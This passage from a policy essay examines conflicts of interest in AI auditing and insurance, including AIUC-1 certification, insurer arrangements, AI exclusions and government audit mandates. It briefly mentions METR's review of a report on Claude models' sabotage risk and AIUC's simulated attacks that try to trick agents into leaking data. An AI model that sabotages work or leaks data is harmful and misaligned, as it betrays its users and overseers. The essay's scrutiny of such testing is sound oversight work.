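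Outsiders can rarely tell how thorough an evaluation was. Developers usually negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator that sets out what it may test and publish. Testing rarely lasts more than a few weeks and often takes only days. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, whereas bond investors in 2006 at least knew which agency had rated a bond.

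Some developers have allowed more scrutiny. Anthropic let METR review the methods and evidence behind its report on the risk of sabotage by two Claude models. METR has also read the unredacted version of a safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contract terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. A non-profit body, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. These measures would reduce developers' leverage over auditors, no matter who paid the auditor.

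### Who pays for an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC-1 serves a different market, companies that sell AI agents (programs that can take actions such as sending emails or changing files). AIUC wrote the standard with help from outside security groups and Stanford researchers. According to the accounting and consulting firm Sensiba, more than 250 security leaders from large companies back it. Many of their companies buy agents and could lose data or money if one failed, so they have a reason to want a strict standard, as lamp buyers did with UL.

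According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff compare the seller's policies and safeguards with the standard, then help the seller fill any gaps. Next, AIUC tests the seller's AI agent with simulated attacks, such as messages meant to trick it into leaking data. Finally, an accredited audit firm examines the evidence and decides whether the seller meets the standard. AIUC issues the certificate, which lasts a year, and repeats its technical tests every quarter.

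Schellman, an American firm that audits companies' security controls, became the first accredited auditor in February 2026. Sensiba's later announcement lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as well. Sensiba itself had only provisional accreditation, pending a "witness audit", a trial audit under observation. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of the seller's policies and operational controls.

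The seller chooses the audit firm and pays for the audit. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that there is no list price and that the cost depends partly on which auditor the seller picks. The firms' fees are not public. In the November 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dattani said that insurers had historically funded both standards and auditors. With AIUC-1, the companies seeking certificates fund them instead.

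In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser warns that auditors compete for repeat business, and that some firms' promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2, a common report on a company's security controls. The seller also decides which agent to submit, because AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent. A buyer might therefore assume that a valid certificate for one product covers another.

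Some of the scheme's rules protect the audit firm's independence. According to an AWS Marketplace (2026) listing for help with audit preparation, the auditing firm cannot provide such help itself. Schellman also states that it acts only as an assessor. But Schellman and Sensiba both sell audits against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and encourage companies to combine that certification with AIUC-1. A firm that failed a client under AIUC-1 might therefore lose that client's other work.

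AIUC itself has a greater conflict of interest, because it helps sellers meet the standard and then tests whether they do. Rating agencies had the same conflict when they advised banks on deals. AIUC also decides which firms may audit, whereas an outside body accredits certifiers under ISO 42001. AIUC can therefore remove a lenient auditor, but only its customers and insurers have that power over AIUC.

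### Who loses money if the agent fails

Licensed insurers pay the claims, not AIUC. Mindgard describes AIUC as a managing general agent for these insurers and names Beazley as one of them. AIUC earns a commission on the premiums and, according to Mindgard, "may" receive another that depends on losses. That fits Dattani's plan to have insurers pay AIUC based on underwriting results, but the contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of AIUC's income depends on claims.

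| Task | Who does it | Who pays for it | Does the pay fall when claims rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the seller and testing the agent | AIUC | The seller | No, though AIUC's insurance income may fall |
| Auditing the evidence | An accredited firm that the seller chooses | The seller | No published term says so |
| Designing and pricing the policy | AIUC | The insurer, by commission | Possibly, in part |
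| Paying claims | The insurer | The policyholder, through premiums | The insurer bears the loss |

An ordinary commission on premiums rewards AIUC for selling more policies, much as rating agencies earned more by rating more deals. In the earlier example, refusing a developer cost AIUC about nine times as much as passing it wrongly. With a 15% commission on the developer's $500,000 premium, refusing would cost AIUC another $75,000. AIUC would then need about 78% of the insurer's underwriting profit, instead of 5%, for a wrong pass to cost it as much as a refusal.

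Kvist's other safeguard, the threat that AIUC will lose its insurers, works only if they notice that AIUC has been lenient. An insurer that has covered AI agents for only a year or two will have few claims to judge by.

Insurance also makes the certificate more valuable to the seller. Kvist told Fortune in 2025 that agents that passed the audit could get better insurance terms, as cars with airbags do. A 20% discount on a $500,000 annual premium would save the seller $100,000 a year. The discount gives careful sellers a reason to improve their agents and careless ones a reason to look for an easy auditor.

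### Armilla and Munich Re

Armilla, a Canadian company founded in 2020, deals with customers directly, without a separate audit firm in between. *Armilla AI*, published by Lloyd's of London, describes it as a managing general agent and coverholder that sells only AI liability insurance. A coverholder is a firm that may sell policies on behalf of Lloyd's syndicates, the groups of investors that take on the risks.

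Agentinsured, an unsigned website about AI insurance, reports that Armilla tests AI systems and sells cover under an agreement with the insurer Chaucer. The agreement limits which risks Armilla can accept and how much cover it can sell, and Chaucer's syndicate can audit its decisions. The syndicate carries the risk, so it would pay a customer's claim even if Armilla had closed.

This arrangement is close to Weil's simplest plan, in which the insurer does the auditing. A customer cannot choose a lenient outside auditor, though it can look for another insurer. But the testers work for Armilla, while the syndicate loses the money if they are wrong. Armilla's commission terms are not public, so it is unclear how much of a loss Armilla would share.

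Munich Re, the German reinsurer behind the aiSure policy, carries AI risk on its own books, so it loses money when it misjudges a system. How it pays individual assessors is not public, and salaried staff may lose nothing when a claim arrives.

Its subsidiary HSB, formerly Hartford Steam Boiler, once inspected every boiler it insured. According to Agentinsured, HSB launched a policy for small businesses in March 2026 that covers injuries, property damage and advertising claims arising from AI. Other insurers distribute it. It would be hard to pay for an inspection of each customer's AI out of small premiums, and the same problem led many cyber insurers to rely on questionnaires.

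Agentinsured also reports that insurers accept outside checks against several standards, including AIUC-1, and that customers with such checks get through underwriting faster. An insurer that relies on these certificates is in a similar position to the investors who bought AAA bonds, because the party being assessed paid for the assessment. However, the insurer can stop accepting a certifier's certificates if the companies it certified make too many claims.

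### How exclusions shrink an auditor's possible losses

An auditor with loss-linked pay loses money only when the insurer pays a claim, and many insurers are trying to exclude damage caused by AI from their coverage. Agentinsured lists Great American, Chubb and W.R. Berkley among the companies filing exclusions. CSIS wants state insurance commissioners to set up a working group with federal officials before the first round of exclusions becomes a second generation of standard wordings.

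Exclusions have also created a market for separate AI policies. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* that Cowbell, a cyber insurer, introduced one in November for small and medium-sized businesses. It covers situations that ordinary cyber and general liability policies miss as more insurers adopt exclusions drafted by the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wordings.

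Recamara (2026), in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers*, cites an industry report that found that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies never designed for autonomous systems. An insurer that did not mean to cover agents is unlikely to have asked for an audit of one, so if it pays a claim, there may be no auditor whose fee it could reduce.

One incident can also fall under several policies. In a guide for corporate buyers, Chubb lists cyber, crime, professional liability, media, directors' liability and general liability as policies that the same AI incident might trigger. Suppose an agent causes $10 million of damage, and the insurer that hired its auditor pays $2 million while other insurers pay the rest. An auditor that owes 5% of that insurer's claims would pay $100,000, instead of the $500,000 it would owe on the full loss.

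Separate AI insurance policies could eventually make it easier to tie auditors' pay to insurers' losses. If ordinary policies exclude AI and a single AI policy covers it, one insurer will bear the losses from an incident. That insurer will have a reason to hire a good auditor and can tie the auditor's pay to the whole loss. But this works only if businesses buy the new policies. If they don't, the business or its victims will bear the loss, and the auditor will lose nothing.

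Many losses are too small or too awkward to report. Citing a study by the accounting firm EY, Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that large companies were losing around a million dollars from AI and smaller ones up to tens of thousands. He thought insurers might not see these losses because companies were writing them off. AIUC therefore hopes to price policies partly from the results of its simulated attacks, which would give insurers some information before any customer files a claim.

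### Rules that make companies hire auditors

On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that it has four layers of oversight and that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

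Six large technology companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the Trump administration's AI task force on December 3 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). By the end of December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). There is no penalty for missing the deadline.

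The accord follows the auditee-pays model, since each company hires its own auditor. The companies also have to choose their auditors before the rules are complete. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that control standards and board reviews are scheduled for January. A company could choose an auditor partly for the auditor's views on what those controls should require.

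The small number of clients adds to the pressure. If one firm audited all six companies for equal fees, losing one would cost it a sixth of its AI audit income. The few investment banks that brought the rating agencies most of their mortgage deals had similar power over them. A large accounting firm with thousands of other clients would depend less on any one AI company, but it would need to find people who understand frontier models, and only a few hundred specialists do this work full-time.

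Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the state's SB 315 the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Developers covered by the law will no longer be able to avoid an unwelcome auditor by going without an audit. They will still be able to shop for a lenient one unless someone else chooses the auditor, as Gujarat's compulsory audits showed.

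Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and those that sign are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must undergo independent outside evaluation if they can find qualified assessors. Few assessors are available, so this exception could weaken the requirement considerably. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

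Another approach, which CSIS recommends, is for governments to license the firms that check AI systems. CSIS also recommends speeding up work on the standards those firms would apply. Connecticut has chosen to pilot licensed verifiers. California's SB 813, which failed, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would have made a lenient certificate more valuable, just as regulators' use of credit ratings made high ratings more valuable.

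If the state licenses verifiers, it can revoke the licence of a dishonest one, which would then lose all its clients at once. But the state first has to discover the dishonesty, and the power to revoke licences did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. Weil objects that under the American licensing bills, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, and this objection applies even if the state licenses only competent firms. Congress has not made audits compulsory, and the FRONTIER Act, which would create federal demand for them, is still a bill.

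### Lovable's certificate and the four forms of loss-linked pay

In August 2026 Lovable, whose software lets people build apps by describing what they want, became the first coding-agent platform with an AIUC-1 certificate. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that about 80% of the people who build with Lovable are not technical, so few of them could check the code themselves. The certificate is based on 51 requirements and quarterly attacks on the agent by outside testers.

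Lovable is a useful test because of the insurance. Stan writes that cover through Lloyd's comes with certification and protects customers against the failures the standard is meant to prevent. Mindgard describes the insurance as something a company may buy after it is certified. On Stan's more favourable account, an insurer stands behind the certificate, so the arrangement can be compared with the ways of making an auditor answer to an insurer.

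| Arrangement | Does Lovable's certification match it? |
|---|---|
| The insurer's own employees audit | In part. AIUC tests the agent and arranges the cover, but insurers at Lloyd's pay the claims |
| The insurer hires an outside auditor for a flat fee | No. Under AIUC-1 the seller chooses and pays the audit firm |
| The auditor's fee falls when claims rise | Not for the audit firm, on any published term. Possibly for AIUC, through its commission |
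| The auditor pays a share of each claim | No published term requires it |

If Lovable's agent exposed customers' data and the insurers paid $1 million, the audit firm would keep its fee, though it could lose its accreditation if AIUC decided it was careless. AIUC would keep what Lovable paid for certification. If AIUC also had a 5% profit commission, the claim would reduce that commission by at most $50,000. The insurers, which neither chose the audit firm nor ran the tests, would bear at least 95% of the loss.

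AIUC-1 nevertheless requires a fresh technical test every three months, which the rating agencies' clients never faced. These tests resemble the rechecks that exposed false readings in Gujarat, but AIUC runs both the original test and the repeats. They can therefore catch a seller whose agent has become less safe, but are unlikely to reveal leniency by AIUC. The insurers could pay another firm to repeat a sample of AIUC's tests and hold back part of AIUC's commission when the results disagree.
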